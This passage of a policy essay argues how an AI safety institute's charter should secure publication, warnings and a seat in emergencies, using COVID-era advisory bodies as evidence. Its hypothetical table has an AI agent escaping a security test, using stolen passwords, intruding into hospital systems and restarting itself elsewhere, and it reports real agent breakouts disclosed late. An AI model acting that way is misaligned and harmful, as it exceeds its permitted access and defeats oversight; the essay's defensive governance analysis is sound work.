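The most consequential disclosure came on the evening of 12 October 2020, when the government published the minutes of SAGE's meeting of 21 September. At that meeting SAGE had put a short national lockdown, or "circuit breaker", at the top of a list of measures to consider immediately, but the government chose milder restrictions. The minutes came out hours after the prime minister had announced a system of local restrictions, and the leader of the opposition called for a circuit breaker the next day. England entered a national lockdown on 5 November. Without the minutes, voters could not have known that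 ministers had received this advice six weeks earlier.

Something similar happened in February 2022, when the government ended almost all restrictions and greatly reduced testing. Jarman and colleagues compared that decision with the advice SAGE had given a few days before and concluded that few readers would have seen the advice as a clear mandate.

Ministers still controlled when the minutes and advice were published. The first minutes came out more than two months after the first lockdown began, which Jarman and colleagues thought was too late for effective scrutiny. The September advice took three weeks to appear, so no one outside government could cite it until the new restrictions were settled. A publication deadline needs to be short enough that findings appear while leaders can still change their minds.

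### Chief medical officers' right to speak

Governments give their senior public health doctors very different rights to address the public. Under one of the strongest rules, British Columbia's provincial health officer must report to the public on a health issue whenever they believe doing so would serve the public interest. Canada's federal chief public health officer may publish a report on any public health issue but has no general duty to do so, and the cabinet can dismiss them without cause. Ontario's chief medical officer may report to the public on anything they consider appropriate, and only the legislature can start the process of removing them. England's chief medical officer is a civil servant whose freedom to speak rests mostly on custom.

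These rights did not reliably predict how candid the officers were during the pandemic. Ontario's auditor general found in November 2020 that the province's chief medical officer had not fully used his powers. In May 2021, leaked documents showed that officials in British Columbia had much more detailed local figures on infections and vaccination than they had released. The law let the officer decide how much to report. In England, chief medical officer Chris Whitty stood beside the prime minister on 12 October 2020 and said he was not confident that the basic measures planned for the worst-hit areas would be enough.

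Temperament and political circumstances probably explain much of the difference, and a few officers are too small a sample to rank the laws. But their cases are reason enough not to let publication depend on one person's courage. An institute should publish its findings by default, and its director should also have a personal right to speak. That right matters most when a minister misquotes a finding, so the statute should explicitly allow the director to correct any public statement about the institute's work.

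### Australia's Act, section by section

Australia made publication the default in a public health agency's founding law. Parliament passed the Australian Centre for Disease Control Act on 6 November 2025, and the agency opened on 1 January 2026. The table draws on the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025) and the Parliamentary Library's *Australian Centre for Disease Control Bill 2025* (2025), which describe the bill as introduced. The Senate later made six amendments, but the section numbers here match the final Act.

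| Section | Main provision | What a hostile minister could still try |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The agency is separate from the health department | Ask parliament to repeal the Act |
| 10 | The minister appoints a qualified Director-General for five years and may reappoint them | Choose a qualified ally |
| 11 | The Director-General may give advice without a request | Ignore it |
| 17 | The Director-General's appointment can end early only on limited grounds | Allege misbehaviour |
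| 20 | The duty to publish covers written advice to governments that contains recommendations | Ask for advice by phone, or for figures alone |
| 21 | The advice and its reasoning must appear within 30 days of approval | Decide before day 30 |
| 22 | The Director-General must leave out exempt material and publish the rest where possible | Press for a broad reading of the exemptions |
| 23 | The minister may make rules about publication, including whom to consult | Add slow consultations |

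Australia's health minister, Mark Butler, told parliament that the Director-General of the Australian CDC would not be subject to direction from him, his department's secretary "or anyone else, for that matter". He was answering an independent member's question about the dismissal of Susan Monarez from the American CDC (Scamps, *Question to the Health Minister on the independence of Australia's CDC*). The Act's list of sections has no heading for independence (Federal Register of Legislation, *Australian Centre for Disease Control Act 2025*, 2025). Anyone who copies the Act should put the bar on directions in its own section, so that a director can easily cite it.

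Scamps wanted the minister to choose the Director-General from an independent panel's shortlist. Butler replied that government policy already provided for advertising, interviews and a shortlist, and that the panel would probably include his department's secretary. A later minister could change that policy without amending the Act. A Director-General in their fourth or fifth year also has a reason to avoid offending the minister, because they could be given a second term.

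Butler said that the government could remove the Director-General only for misbehaviour or physical or mental incapacity, never for giving advice it disagreed with. This is a good, narrow rule, but someone still has to judge what counts as misbehaviour.

The duty to publish in section 20 is narrower than the full transparency the government talks about. It would not cover a spreadsheet showing that infections have doubled, because the spreadsheet contains no recommendation. An AI safety institute mainly produces test results, and under this wording it could keep most of them secret. The 30-day deadline also runs from when the advice is approved, so a draft that nobody approves never has to be published.

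The Act borrows many of its exceptions from Australia's freedom of information law. Butler explained in the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights scrutiny report* (2025) that exempt material includes everything listed in one division of that law. The division covers national security and cabinet documents, and ministers decide what goes to cabinet. If parliament widened one of those exemptions, the agency would have to publish less, even if its own Act stayed the same. A bill to amend the freedom of information law was before parliament at the time, and the Parliamentary Library doubted whether the new agency would be as open as the official COVID-19 inquiry had wanted.

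The Act adds an exception for material that could create an unreasonable risk of harm to a person or group. The government's example was advice on sexually transmitted infections that might stigmatise a particular community. The Act also protects personal and commercially confidential information. The commercial exception does little damage in public health, where most data comes from hospitals and laboratories. In an AI safety institute's charter, it could cover almost all of the institute's findings, because nearly every result about an unreleased model depends on access that a company grants in confidence.

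The publication division contains no review of a decision to withhold advice, although a person whom the Director-General orders to hand over information can ask a tribunal to review that order. The agency must publish registers of its agreements with outside bodies and its orders for information, but the Act's headings include no register of withheld advice. Somebody could request withheld advice under freedom of information law, but they would need to know what to ask for. The Advisory Council cannot provide an independent check, because the minister appoints most of its members and the Director-General chairs it. The Public Health Association of Australia had argued for a governing board instead.

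Section 77A requires annual reporting on pandemic preparedness and the health effects of climate change. An annual duty to report on a named subject is hard to evade unnoticed, because everyone knows when the report is due. Section 78 requires a review of the whole Act every five years.

### The Australian agency since January 2026

The minister appointed Zoe Wainer, a doctor and former senior health official in the state of Victoria, as the first Director-General of the Australian CDC, which has about 250 staff. The World Health Organization declared an Ebola outbreak in central Africa an international emergency on 17 May 2026. Two days later, the agency published an assessment that rated the risk to Australia as low, according to Lab Online's *Australian CDC issues update in wake of Ebola outbreak* (2026). By 9 June it had published its fourth report on the outbreak, and it has since issued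 an annual report on its first six months.

Other parts of the design took longer. In June the agency was still inviting people to apply for its Advisory Council (Australian CDC's *Our role and priorities*). The bill required the Director-General to consult that council before ordering anyone to hand over information, so the agency probably could not use this power for at least its first five months. The delay may have been unintentional, but a hostile minister could cause the same delay by leaving the seats empty. A charter should let the director use the power without consulting the council until the minister has filled its seats.

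The Ebola reports are good evidence that the agency can publish quickly, but weak evidence that the law works under pressure, because a low risk rating embarrasses nobody and the government that created the agency is still in office. A change of government would be a better test, since the opposition said before the 2025 election that nobody had made the case for such a body. The Australian CDC's *Legislation and transparency* says that the agency may withhold advice for reasons such as national security or harm to communities, but outsiders cannot tell from it how often the agency has done so.

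### A tiered rule for AI test results

An AI safety institute cannot publish everything, because some details would help attackers. Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as how they built a model or when they plan to release it. But most reports mix a small amount of dangerous detail with conclusions that are safe to print, and the publication procedure should separate the two before anyone argues about secrecy.

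Suppose testers switch off a model's safeguards and let it try 40 times to break into a simulated company network. It succeeds 14 times, while its predecessor succeeded three times. Those numbers help voters, legislators and companies that might buy the model. They hardly help an attacker, who would gain a great deal from the list of weaknesses the model exploited.

| Tier | Contents | Readers | Deadline |
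|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Model, test conditions, main results, comparison with earlier models, uncertainty | Everyone | Day 30 after testing ends, or the model's release if later, but never after day 90 |
| Restricted report | Full methods and results, including dangerous details | Minister, security agencies, developer, cleared legislators, independent reviewer | Day 10 |
| Sealed record | Raw results and dated drafts | Institute and reviewer | Continuous |

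The statute could set out the procedure as follows:

1. The institute enters each evaluation in a numbered public register before testing starts. It may leave out the names of the developer and model until the summary is due.
2. On day 10 it sends the restricted report to all its readers at once, so that the minister does not see it first.
3. By day 17 the developer may identify trade secrets and the minister may identify security risks. Both must do so in writing and passage by passage.
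4. The director decides what to leave out of the summary. Each omission carries a written reason, the name of whoever asked for it and an expiry date no more than six months away.
5. The reviewer, a judge or auditor with security clearance whom the legislature appoints, checks every omission by day 30 and may restore the text. The minister may ask a court to stop the reviewer.
6. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the summary comes out without the disputed passages. If the director misses the deadline for the summary, the legislative committee may publish it.

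The 30-day publication deadline runs from the end of testing because, if it ran from approval, anyone could delay publication by postponing approval. The director may publish earlier in an emergency, when waiting 30 days would be far too long.

The law should allow text to be omitted only if it would materially help someone cause serious harm, or if it reveals a trade secret the public does not need in order to understand the danger. It should also list forbidden reasons, including embarrassment and the effect on a company's share price. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbade officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment. Such a ban achieves little unless someone outside the government can read the withheld text and enforce the ban.

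Publishing even the main finding can sometimes be dangerous. If a freely downloadable model gives real help with making a pathogen, publishing its name would help criminals find it, and the developer cannot recall it. Security researchers with a similar problem give software companies time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. That works less well when no fix is possible. In those cases, the reviewer should be able to approve a public summary that describes the danger without naming the model, while legislators and security agencies get the name.

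The most serious objection is that developers who test voluntarily may stop cooperating if they expect bad publicity. No clause can remove that risk, but an institute can reduce it by agreeing publication terms when it negotiates access and by recording publicly which developers refused. An institute can reasonably let a developer influence when a finding is published in exchange for access to an unreleased model, but giving the developer a veto over publication would leave a politically independent institute captured by industry.

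### How a hostile leader could abuse the security exception

A hostile leader could hide a report without lying about it, most easily by classifying the whole document because of one dangerous paragraph. The passage-by-passage rule is meant to prevent this, and a breach would be visible because the register would show a finished evaluation with no summary.

Delay is harder to recognise as political interference than a refusal to publish. In October 2019 the committee that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference, which he had to clear before publication. The committee's chair said the agencies had already approved the text. The government said the review was taking a normal length of time, and it did not clear the report before the general election on 12 December. The report was not published until July 2020, partly because parliament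 took months to appoint a new committee. A fixed deadline would have applied whatever the government's motive, which remains disputed.

A leader could also use the exception selectively, releasing reports on foreign models and withholding those on domestic ones. Suppose an institute evaluates six foreign and six domestic models in a year, and officials withhold four summaries, all on domestic models. Four summaries picked at random would all be on domestic models about 3 per cent of the time (15 of 495 possible combinations). The pattern is suspicious but does not prove abuse, since the domestic reports may contain more secrets. The reviewer can use it to decide which cases to examine, then compare the written reasons for withholding with the restricted reports.

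Other signs of political capture would include a rise in omissions from published findings before an election, expiry dates on omissions that officials keep extending, and a reviewer who restores far more text than before. Foreign institutes and developers also publish test results, so a summary that leaves out a danger they describe would need explaining. Each year the reviewer should publish the number of omissions by reason, by who requested them and by whether the developer was foreign or domestic. These totals would not help an attacker, so a government would have difficulty justifying their classification on security grounds.

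## Keeping a place in decisions during an emergency

An institute can keep its director, staff and right to publish throughout an emergency and still have no influence if leaders move decisions to a body where it has no seat. It can publish its findings, but they may not reach the people making those decisions in time.

Leaders often have good reasons to create a new body at the centre of government during an emergency. An AI-driven attack on hospitals, for example, involves the health ministry, the intelligence services, the police and several software companies, and no standing agency can direct them all. The new body can, but whoever creates it also chooses whose evidence it hears.

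### The White House task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It coordinates federal policy on advanced AI and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists its four leaders: the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who chairs it; the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson; the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael; and the head of the federal personnel office, Scott Kupor. None of them is from the Commerce Department, which houses the US AI testing centre.

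The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover the control of models as well as cyber security and biosecurity, the testing centre's two main subjects. Outside advisers may take a broader view than a small testing unit, and they can ask the centre for its results, but they will decide which of those results to include in their report to the force.

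On 3 December the task force agreed on deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

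This is progress, since the companies' September accord with the White House had no dates. But as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays is also more exposed to industry capture than a government tester. If the force relied on auditors' reports instead of the centre's, it would have weaker evidence even if no one had interfered with the centre.

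### The argument that new advisers exist to take the blame

Many governments created an ad hoc advisory body for COVID-19 even though they already had a public health agency. *Bespoke scapegoats* (Koppl, Pronin and colleagues, 2023) argues that they did so largely to manage blame. Voters expect the government to act in a long national crisis, so it cannot easily pass responsibility to local authorities. But it can say that experts required an unpopular policy, or blame the experts if the policy fails.

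Standing experts are awkward scapegoats. Their advice limits what leaders can do, and they can "bite back" by criticising the government in public. Koppl and colleagues think an ad hoc body avoids both problems because of four properties:

- It is small, visible and official, so blame sticks to it.
- The government can create, dissolve and replace it at will.
- The government picks the members and can choose people who agree with one another.
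- The members' expertise lets leaders present the advice as something a responsible government has to obey.

Poland's prime minister set up a Medical Council in November 2020. On 14 January 2022, 13 of its 17 members resigned, protesting that the government was ignoring their recommendations. A week later he abolished the council and created a new one the same day.

Poland also counts against parts of the theory. The mass resignation was the kind of public criticism that an ad hoc body supposedly makes unlikely. The theory also predicts narrow membership, but the new council was broader than the old one, with 29 members who included economists and representatives of institutions. Koppl and colleagues propose that the legislature vet members so that they represent a wide range of interests, yet they judged the broader Polish council to be probably less independent. A legislature would have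 to consider who can dismiss the members as well as what they know.

The study is exploratory and covers six countries. The researchers used these cases to develop their hypotheses, so the same cases cannot test them. Some of the classification is open to dispute. The study treats SAGE, the British panel, as ad hoc because the government activates it for each emergency and it has no fixed membership, while Jarman and colleagues list it as an established committee. Governments may also have had an innocent reason for creating most of these bodies, since they faced a new virus and needed modellers their agencies did not employ.

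### France and Germany as a test

Neither France nor Germany was in the sample, so they make a fairer test.

France had a standing High Council of Public Health, yet President Macron took advice from at least four ad hoc councils. The best known, the scientific council, began work in March 2020, and parliament wrote it into law that month. The president of each chamber named a member, the council had to publish its opinions without delay, and it would dissolve when the state of health emergency ended.

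The council contradicted President Macron in April 2020, advising that schools stay closed until September after he had announced that they would start to reopen on 11 May. Once its opinion was public, anyone could see that the decision to reopen was his. But he took the main decisions in the secret Defence Council, a committee of senior ministers and security officials that he chairs. The law gave the scientists a role in the emergency but no place in those meetings. It also did not fully guarantee publication. Jarman and colleagues found that some of the scientific council's recommendations came out late, and that some from a separate council on vaccines never came out.

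In *There Is No One Truth*, Braun, Sell and colleagues identified six ad hoc committees that advised the federal government or a state government in Germany between 2021 and 2023, and analysed interviews with 11 members. One member said that politicians presented unpopular measures as the experts' advice and popular ones as their own decisions, as the blame theory predicts. Another called the federal committee a "show commission" meant to appease the public. Braun and colleagues did not consider that view representative, and several members readily accepted that elected leaders should decide.

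The federal committee's membership fits the theory poorly. The government appointed both Christian Drosten and Hendrik Streeck, virologists who had disagreed publicly about restrictions, along with the head of the Robert Koch Institute. The institute, a standing agency, also continued to publish its own advice. On 21 December 2021, hours before federal and state leaders met, it published a paper calling for stricter limits on contacts than they were planning. The health minister complained that it had not cleared the paper with him.

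Shifting blame therefore seems to explain how leaders sometimes used these committees better than it explains why they created them. It explains the Super Intelligence Force even less well, because the president's own senior officials lead it and blaming them would reflect on him. The motive hardly matters when drafting a charter, because a government that controls who sits on an advisory body, what questions it considers and how long it lasts can misuse that control later, even if it set the body up in good faith.

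### Unasked questions and uncalled meetings

Leaders can avoid having to overrule advice by not asking for it. The British government mainly asked SAGE how different policies would affect the spread of the virus and the load on hospitals, and showed little interest in the trade-offs between policies. Graham Medley, a modeller on the panel, defended this practice, writing that every model contains an assumption about policy, so it makes sense for policymakers to say what would help them decide.

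Time is scarce in an emergency, including for AI testers, but harm comes when leaders treat the answer to a narrow question as if it settled a broad one. Suppose a minister asks an institute whether a model can attack the power grid without human help. The testers correctly answer no, and the minister announces that the grid is safe without having asked whether the model would let a skilled attacker do in a day what used to take a month.

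A government can also exclude its advisers simply by not calling a meeting. SAGE did not meet for long periods of 2021, supposedly because the government was not seeking its advice. In the United States, President Trump proposed in early May 2020 to phase out his coronavirus task force. After a backlash he said it would continue "indefinitely", but by the end of the month it was meeting once a week instead of every day, according to Koppl and colleagues.

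Advisers may meet less often for innocent reasons, such as falling infections or the demands of their other jobs. But if leaders have stopped listening, there is no dismissal or altered report to show it, so outsiders have little to object to.

### The US booster disputes

Leaders of both American parties have bypassed expert committees. On 18 August 2021, President Biden's senior health officials announced a plan to offer booster doses to all adults from the week of 20 September, if the FDA and the CDC's advisers agreed. They said protection against infection was fading as the Delta variant spread, and they wanted to be ready in case protection against severe illness faded too.

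Several experts thought the evidence did not yet support the booster plan. Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, two senior FDA vaccine regulators whose departures the agency had just announced, co-wrote an article in *The Lancet* arguing that the general population did not yet need boosters. On 17 September the FDA's outside advisers voted 16–2 against approving Pfizer's booster for everyone aged 16 and over. They then unanimously supported it for people over 65 or at high risk of severe disease.

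The CDC's committee met the following week and voted 9–6 against boosters for people whose only extra risk came from their jobs. The CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, recommended them anyway within hours, in line with the FDA's authorisation. She said that in a pandemic officials must act on imperfect data, and called the question a scientific close call.

Walensky overruled her advisers openly. The public could see the vote, her decision and her reasons on the same day, and she did not claim that the committee agreed with her. Although the August announcement was formally conditional on the reviewers' agreement, it is harder to defend because it pressured them before they had met.

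Officials later skipped some of the advisory meetings. The FDA authorised boosters for all adults on 19 November 2021 without convening its advisers, saying the applications raised no questions that would benefit from more discussion. The CDC's committee met that day and agreed unanimously. In March 2022 the FDA authorised a second booster for people over 50, again without a meeting, and the CDC adopted it without a vote by its own committee. The FDA's advisers met a week later to discuss booster policy in general.

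Because the advisory committee did not meet, nobody can tell whether these decisions departed from expert advice. The officials still had a reasonable case for acting without a meeting, since the advisers had already debated boosters at length, the Omicron variant was spreading fast, and older people had the most to gain.

A charter has to distinguish between overruling experts, distorting their findings and bypassing them. It should allow leaders to overrule a finding openly, as long as the finding stays intact on the record. It should forbid them to distort one, as the British government came close to doing when it ended most Covid restrictions in February 2022. It cannot forbid leaders to bypass the experts, because leaders need not consult anyone on every decision, but it can let the experts speak without being asked.

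### How close the experts should be

Howard and colleagues describe a trade-off between independence and control. Independent figures are more credible, so leaders can use them to win public compliance, but opponents can also use them against the government. Being close to government helps advisers give timely advice. Howard and colleagues quote Chris Whitty, who wrote five years before the pandemic that a paper that is 80 per cent right before a decision is worth ten that are 95 per cent right afterwards.

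The German committees show what closeness looked like in practice:

| Committee | Politicians' part in meetings | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Present throughout | Public statements |
| Thuringia | Present for some items | Public statements |
| Schleswig-Holstein | State premier led, sometimes with the whole cabinet | None issued after meetings |
| Bavaria | Fixed appointments with the ministry | None issued after meetings |

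One member suspected that having politicians in the room made experts more eager to be liked. But the Schleswig-Holstein committee had more influence than most advisers have, because the state cabinet based its decisions directly on the committee's proposals.

The federal committee met with politicians throughout and still published its statements, so an agency can work closely with politicians and keep a record. An institute can do both if its testers agree on a finding and file it before the director goes into the meeting. Leaders can then ask any questions they like, and the testers answer in writing. The filed finding may not address the leaders' latest question, but that is a smaller problem than a finding that changes in front of the minister.

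### Rules for the charter

The director should have a legal seat on any body that coordinates the government's response to a serious AI incident. France's experience is why the law should define that body by its function and not its name. If the law names one committee, leaders can make the decisions in another. The director should have the right to receive papers and to speak, but not to vote, because the response is a matter for elected leaders. However, no statute will stop those leaders from settling everything by telephone beforehand.

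The no-instruction clause proposed earlier already lets the institute start its own inquiries, and the charter should also let it convene its advisers without a request. The institute could then investigate and get advice even when no one asks it a question or calls a meeting. To use these powers, it needs some testers and computing time that ministers' requests cannot use up.

A duty to warn takes the decision to raise the alarm away from a director who may fear being wrong. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on disease outbreaks, contain a good model. They put four questions to a government, such as whether an event is unexpected and whether it could spread abroad, and two positive answers oblige it to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. An AI charter could require a warning within three hours of the institute's learning that any two of these are true:

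1. A model has entered outside systems without permission.
2. Its developer cannot confirm that it has stopped.
3. The incident affects an essential service.
4. Other models on sale have the same weakness.

Any trigger for issuing warnings will produce false alarms. If an institute receives 40 incident reports a year, two of them serious, and the trigger catches both but also one in ten of the rest, the institute will issue about six warnings, four of them false. Leaders can tolerate this many false alarms in confidential messages, but the public would soon stop listening. Warnings should therefore go first to leaders, security agencies and the responsible legislative committee.

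Comply or explain worked on a small scale in Thuringia, where the committee's papers stated how far scientists disagreed about each topic. When the scientists were unanimous, politicians who departed from their position had to give a more substantial justification. Only one interviewee described this, but the committee's official report supports the account. Under a slower version in American law, the transport secretary has 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board in writing and must give reasons for any refusal.

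During an emergency, leaders should have to answer the agency's recommendations within 24 hours. They may respond with empty phrases, so the law should make them say whether they dispute the agency's finding or accept it but give more weight to something else. A minister who accepts in writing that a model is dangerous cannot credibly claim later that the testers were unsure. The rule should cover only formal recommendations, because officials who had to answer every email from the agency would probably start ignoring them.

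Finally, emergency transfers of staff or functions need an expiry date, because temporary arrangements tend to last. The consultancy McKinsey was meant to help the French health ministry with the first three weeks of vaccination but stayed for 14 months, at a cost of €11.6 million. A charter could let a crisis body borrow up to half of an institute's testers for 30 days, with the testers returning after that unless the legislature votes to extend the loan. Such a rule would also have set an end date for the White House's reported plan to move senior officials out of the US centre.

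### The first three days of an AI emergency

Suppose a country has adopted these rules, and a developer's AI agent escapes from a security test.

| Hour | What happens | What the institute does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer finds the agent using stolen passwords on outside servers | Nothing, because nobody has told it |
| 3 | The developer calls and cannot say whether every copy has stopped | Saves the logs and finds that two trigger conditions are true |
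| 6 | Hospitals report intruders in a shared scheduling system | Sends its written warning to all recipients at once |
| 10 | The head of government forms a crisis group | The director takes the institute's seat |
| 14 | The group asks whether the developer can shut the agent down | Answers yes for copies on the developer's computers, and starts its own tests of copies elsewhere |
| 26 | In 7 of 20 trials, the agent restarts itself on another machine | Recommends new passwords and disconnecting the scheduling system |
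| 30 | Leaders order new passwords but keep the system connected | Keeps its recommendation on the record |
| 38 | A spokesman says the institute considers the incident contained | The director corrects him in public |
| 44 | The group asks for nine of the 12 cyber testers | Lends six, for 30 days |
| 50 | Leaders' written reasons fall due | Files them with the recommendation |
| 60 | After 60 trials, the agent has restarted in 15 | Sends leaders the lower estimate |
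| 72 | The crisis continues | Publishes a summary of its findings, its advice and the leaders' reasons |

The decision at hour 30 may be right. Disconnecting the system could force hospitals to cancel operations, and it is the leaders' job to weigh that against the risk of further intrusion. At hour 38 the government goes from overruling the institute to misrepresenting it, because the institute never said the incident was contained.

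The estimate falls from 35 per cent after 20 trials to 25 per cent after 60, and the plausible range for the true rate narrows from 15–59 per cent to 15–38 per cent. The institute should give the range from the start, since leaders who hear only "35 per cent" on the second day may dismiss the testers as alarmists when the estimate falls on the third.

The institute's place in decisions is weakest at the start of an emergency, because no rule about the institute can help until somebody tells it what has happened. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of other breakouts. The disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

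In October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Michael took charge of building a system to warn the government early of breaches and hacks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November, the force discussed national standards for reporting incidents. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire the following month, which would give companies' lawyers a new reason for caution.

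In Washington, the later hours would go differently than in the table. Michael's system would carry the first warning. A Treasury-led clearinghouse would coordinate software patches, and the NSA runs the classified benchmarking, according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing*. The US AI testing centre might do much of the analysis, but no law gives its director a seat at the force's meetings. The centre's findings might still reach the force through Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who attended the December meeting. The force could give the director a standing seat by amending its own charter, without waiting for Congress, but a later president could remove the seat just as easily.

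## Building backup capacity outside the executive

Most protections in a charter can fail, including a seat on a crisis body. Courts may strike down a rule, or enforce it only after the testers have found other jobs. A charter should therefore plan for losing the institute by ensuring that somebody outside the executive can still test models and report the results.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* applies the engineering idea of graceful degradation to AI policy. A system that degrades gracefully keeps working, though less well, when a part breaks, as an aircraft can still land with a dead engine. The article criticises American AI policy for assuming, under presidents of both parties, that the executive branch will always house the technical experts.

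One example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting an AI danger would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, they could go to federal court. A hostile department could therefore delay a case for six months but could not block it indefinitely. As Asterisk concedes, the department could also quickly reject the complaint for poor reasons, but its position would then be on the record.

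A second team of testers is a poor backup if it depends on the same minister's budget or the same access agreement as the institute, because losing either would stop both teams. Health experts built several backups during and after the pandemic, but most of them shared a dependency of this kind with the government.

### Independent SAGE in Britain

David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, founded Independent SAGE in spring 2020, when the membership of the official panel was still secret. Its 12 unpaid members came from fields such as virology, public health and mathematics. The Citizens, an activist group, supported its broadcasts and publicity. Donations covered the cost, which Independent SAGE put at about £2,000 a month. Clarke reports in *Covid-19's rebel scientists* that one appeal raised about £40,000 from 1,600 people.

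The group collected no data of its own. Christina Pagel, who presented its weekly figures, listed her sources for the official COVID-19 inquiry in Pagel (2023), *Christina Pagel response to the initial Inquiry Letter*, and nearly all were public, such as infection surveys, hospital admissions and school absences. She soon gave up modelling because the government's advisers already included some of the country's best modelling teams. She could take over explaining the numbers when the government ended its daily briefings in June 2020, but she lost access to any figures that officials stopped publishing.

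Independent SAGE had a large audience but little influence over ministers. By October 2021 the media had cited it more than 85,000 times. It advised trade unions, and some opposition politicians supported its main proposal, to eliminate the virus from the country, but the British government never publicly considered doing so. Pagel told Clarke that the people who adopted the group's recommendations "tend to be the ones without that much power".

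Independent SAGE was also less of a rival to SAGE than its name implied. One member, the psychologist Susan Michie, advised both groups, and six of the seven people on Independent SAGE's behavioural panel also sat on an official one. Pagel said the two groups very rarely disagreed. Independent SAGE called for a short lockdown in autumn 2020 only after SAGE had done so. Its main service was to give publicly the kind of advice ministers were receiving in private, which mattered most while the official advice was secret.

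Independent SAGE, an unofficial group of scientists that gave advice on Covid in the UK, handled its own disagreements badly. Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health, asked to add a note of dissent to its reports on face masks and mass testing, but other members objected. A year later, Deenan Pillay, who was then chairing the group, wrote in an email that publishing minority views would "significantly reduce our impact". The group did not renew Pollock's membership. A backup body therefore needs the same duty to record dissent as the institute it backs up.

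### Ontario's science table

By March 2020, the public health agency of the Canadian province of Ontario had lost many of its disease modellers. That month the dean of public health at the University of Toronto brought together modelling groups from four universities. By that summer a broader group, the Ontario COVID-19 Science Advisory Table, was reviewing evidence on vaccines, schools and sick pay. The fullest account of the table is *Institutional boundaries and the challenges of aligning science advice and policy dynamics* (Tuohy, Bevan and Brown, 2023). Brown co-chaired the table, so the article's favourable judgements deserve some caution.

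The members of the Ontario COVID-19 Science Advisory Table were volunteers, a university hosted them, and existing research funds paid for part of the work. The health ministry built a portal that gave the modellers most of the available records, and the Table listed the ministry's head of data and analytics as a member. This gave the scientists far more information than Independent SAGE had, but only as long as the ministry kept the portal open.

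The table could choose its own questions, and its terms of reference required it to publish summaries of its evidence soon after giving them to officials. In April 2021 it publicly set out which measures would work and which would not, and the government reversed several policies shortly afterwards. The table had less success with schools. The premier, Doug Ford, publicly asked it and several other groups for advice, and nearly all of them urged him to reopen schools, but they stayed closed.

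In April 2022 the Ontario COVID-19 Science Advisory Table moved from the university to the provincial agency, which Public Health Ontario (2022) described as a "permanent home". On 18 August the agency told members that it would dissolve the table on 6 September, about five months after the move, according to the table's *Dissolution of the Ontario Science Table* (2022). Ford replied that the agency would absorb the work, CP24 reported in *Ontario science advisory table says that it is being dissolved*.

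He was partly right. The agency set up a committee of 15 outside experts, and Public Health Ontario's *Ontario Public Health Emergencies Science Advisory Committee (OPHESAC)* still listed it in April 2026, led by a former co-chair of the table. But the committee advises the ministry only through the agency. Members of the old table worried that the new committee would not choose its own topics and might struggle to speak publicly, according to The Canadian Press' *Ontario new science table launches this fall* (2022). The agency also stopped updating the table's public dashboard, saying that its own reports contained similar figures (Public Health Ontario announced the committee and the dashboard change on 1 September 2022).

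No public evidence shows that the government meant to punish the scientists, and a standing agency is a reasonable place for such work after an emergency. But the table's independence depended on being hosted by the university, and it lost that host without anyone breaking a rule. Tuohy and colleagues write that the university gave the table freedom but no leverage when it needed a lasting arrangement. An agreement to host backup AI testers should therefore forbid moving them to a government agency without their consent, and guarantee their access to data for a fixed period if the host withdraws.

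### State vaccine alliances and independent reviews

American experts began preparing for the loss of federal vaccine advice before Kennedy dismissed the CDC's advisory committee in June 2025. In April 2025, the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP) at the University of Minnesota started the Vaccine Integrity Project. According to CIDRAP, a foundation set up by the philanthropist Christy Walton gave the project $240,000 without restrictions. The project spent its first months asking which vaccine work people outside the federal government could do (Vaccine Integrity Project, 2026). It later worked with the American Medical Association on advice for the winter of 2026–27.

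On 2 September 2026, several medical societies published recommendations on flu, COVID-19 and RSV vaccines. Landi (2026) wrote in *Leading medical groups release flu, COVID vaccine recommendations as CDC guidance lags* that these were meant to fill a gap left by the federal government. Stein (2026), in *Medical groups offer vaccine guidance to fill federal vacuum*, called the absence of federal guidance unprecedented.

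States gave such advice official force. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance, citing changes in the CDC's leadership and the "compromise of key advisory panels" (West Coast Health Alliance's *Broad consensus on safety benefits of AAP recommended immunizations*, 2026). The alliance was still issuing joint recommendations in September 2026 (Maui Now's *West Coast Health Alliance issues immunization recommendations for 2026-2027*, 2026). By 4 May 2026, 29 states and the District of Columbia relied on a source other than the CDC or its committee for at least some childhood vaccine recommendations, according to the health policy research group KFF (*Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026).

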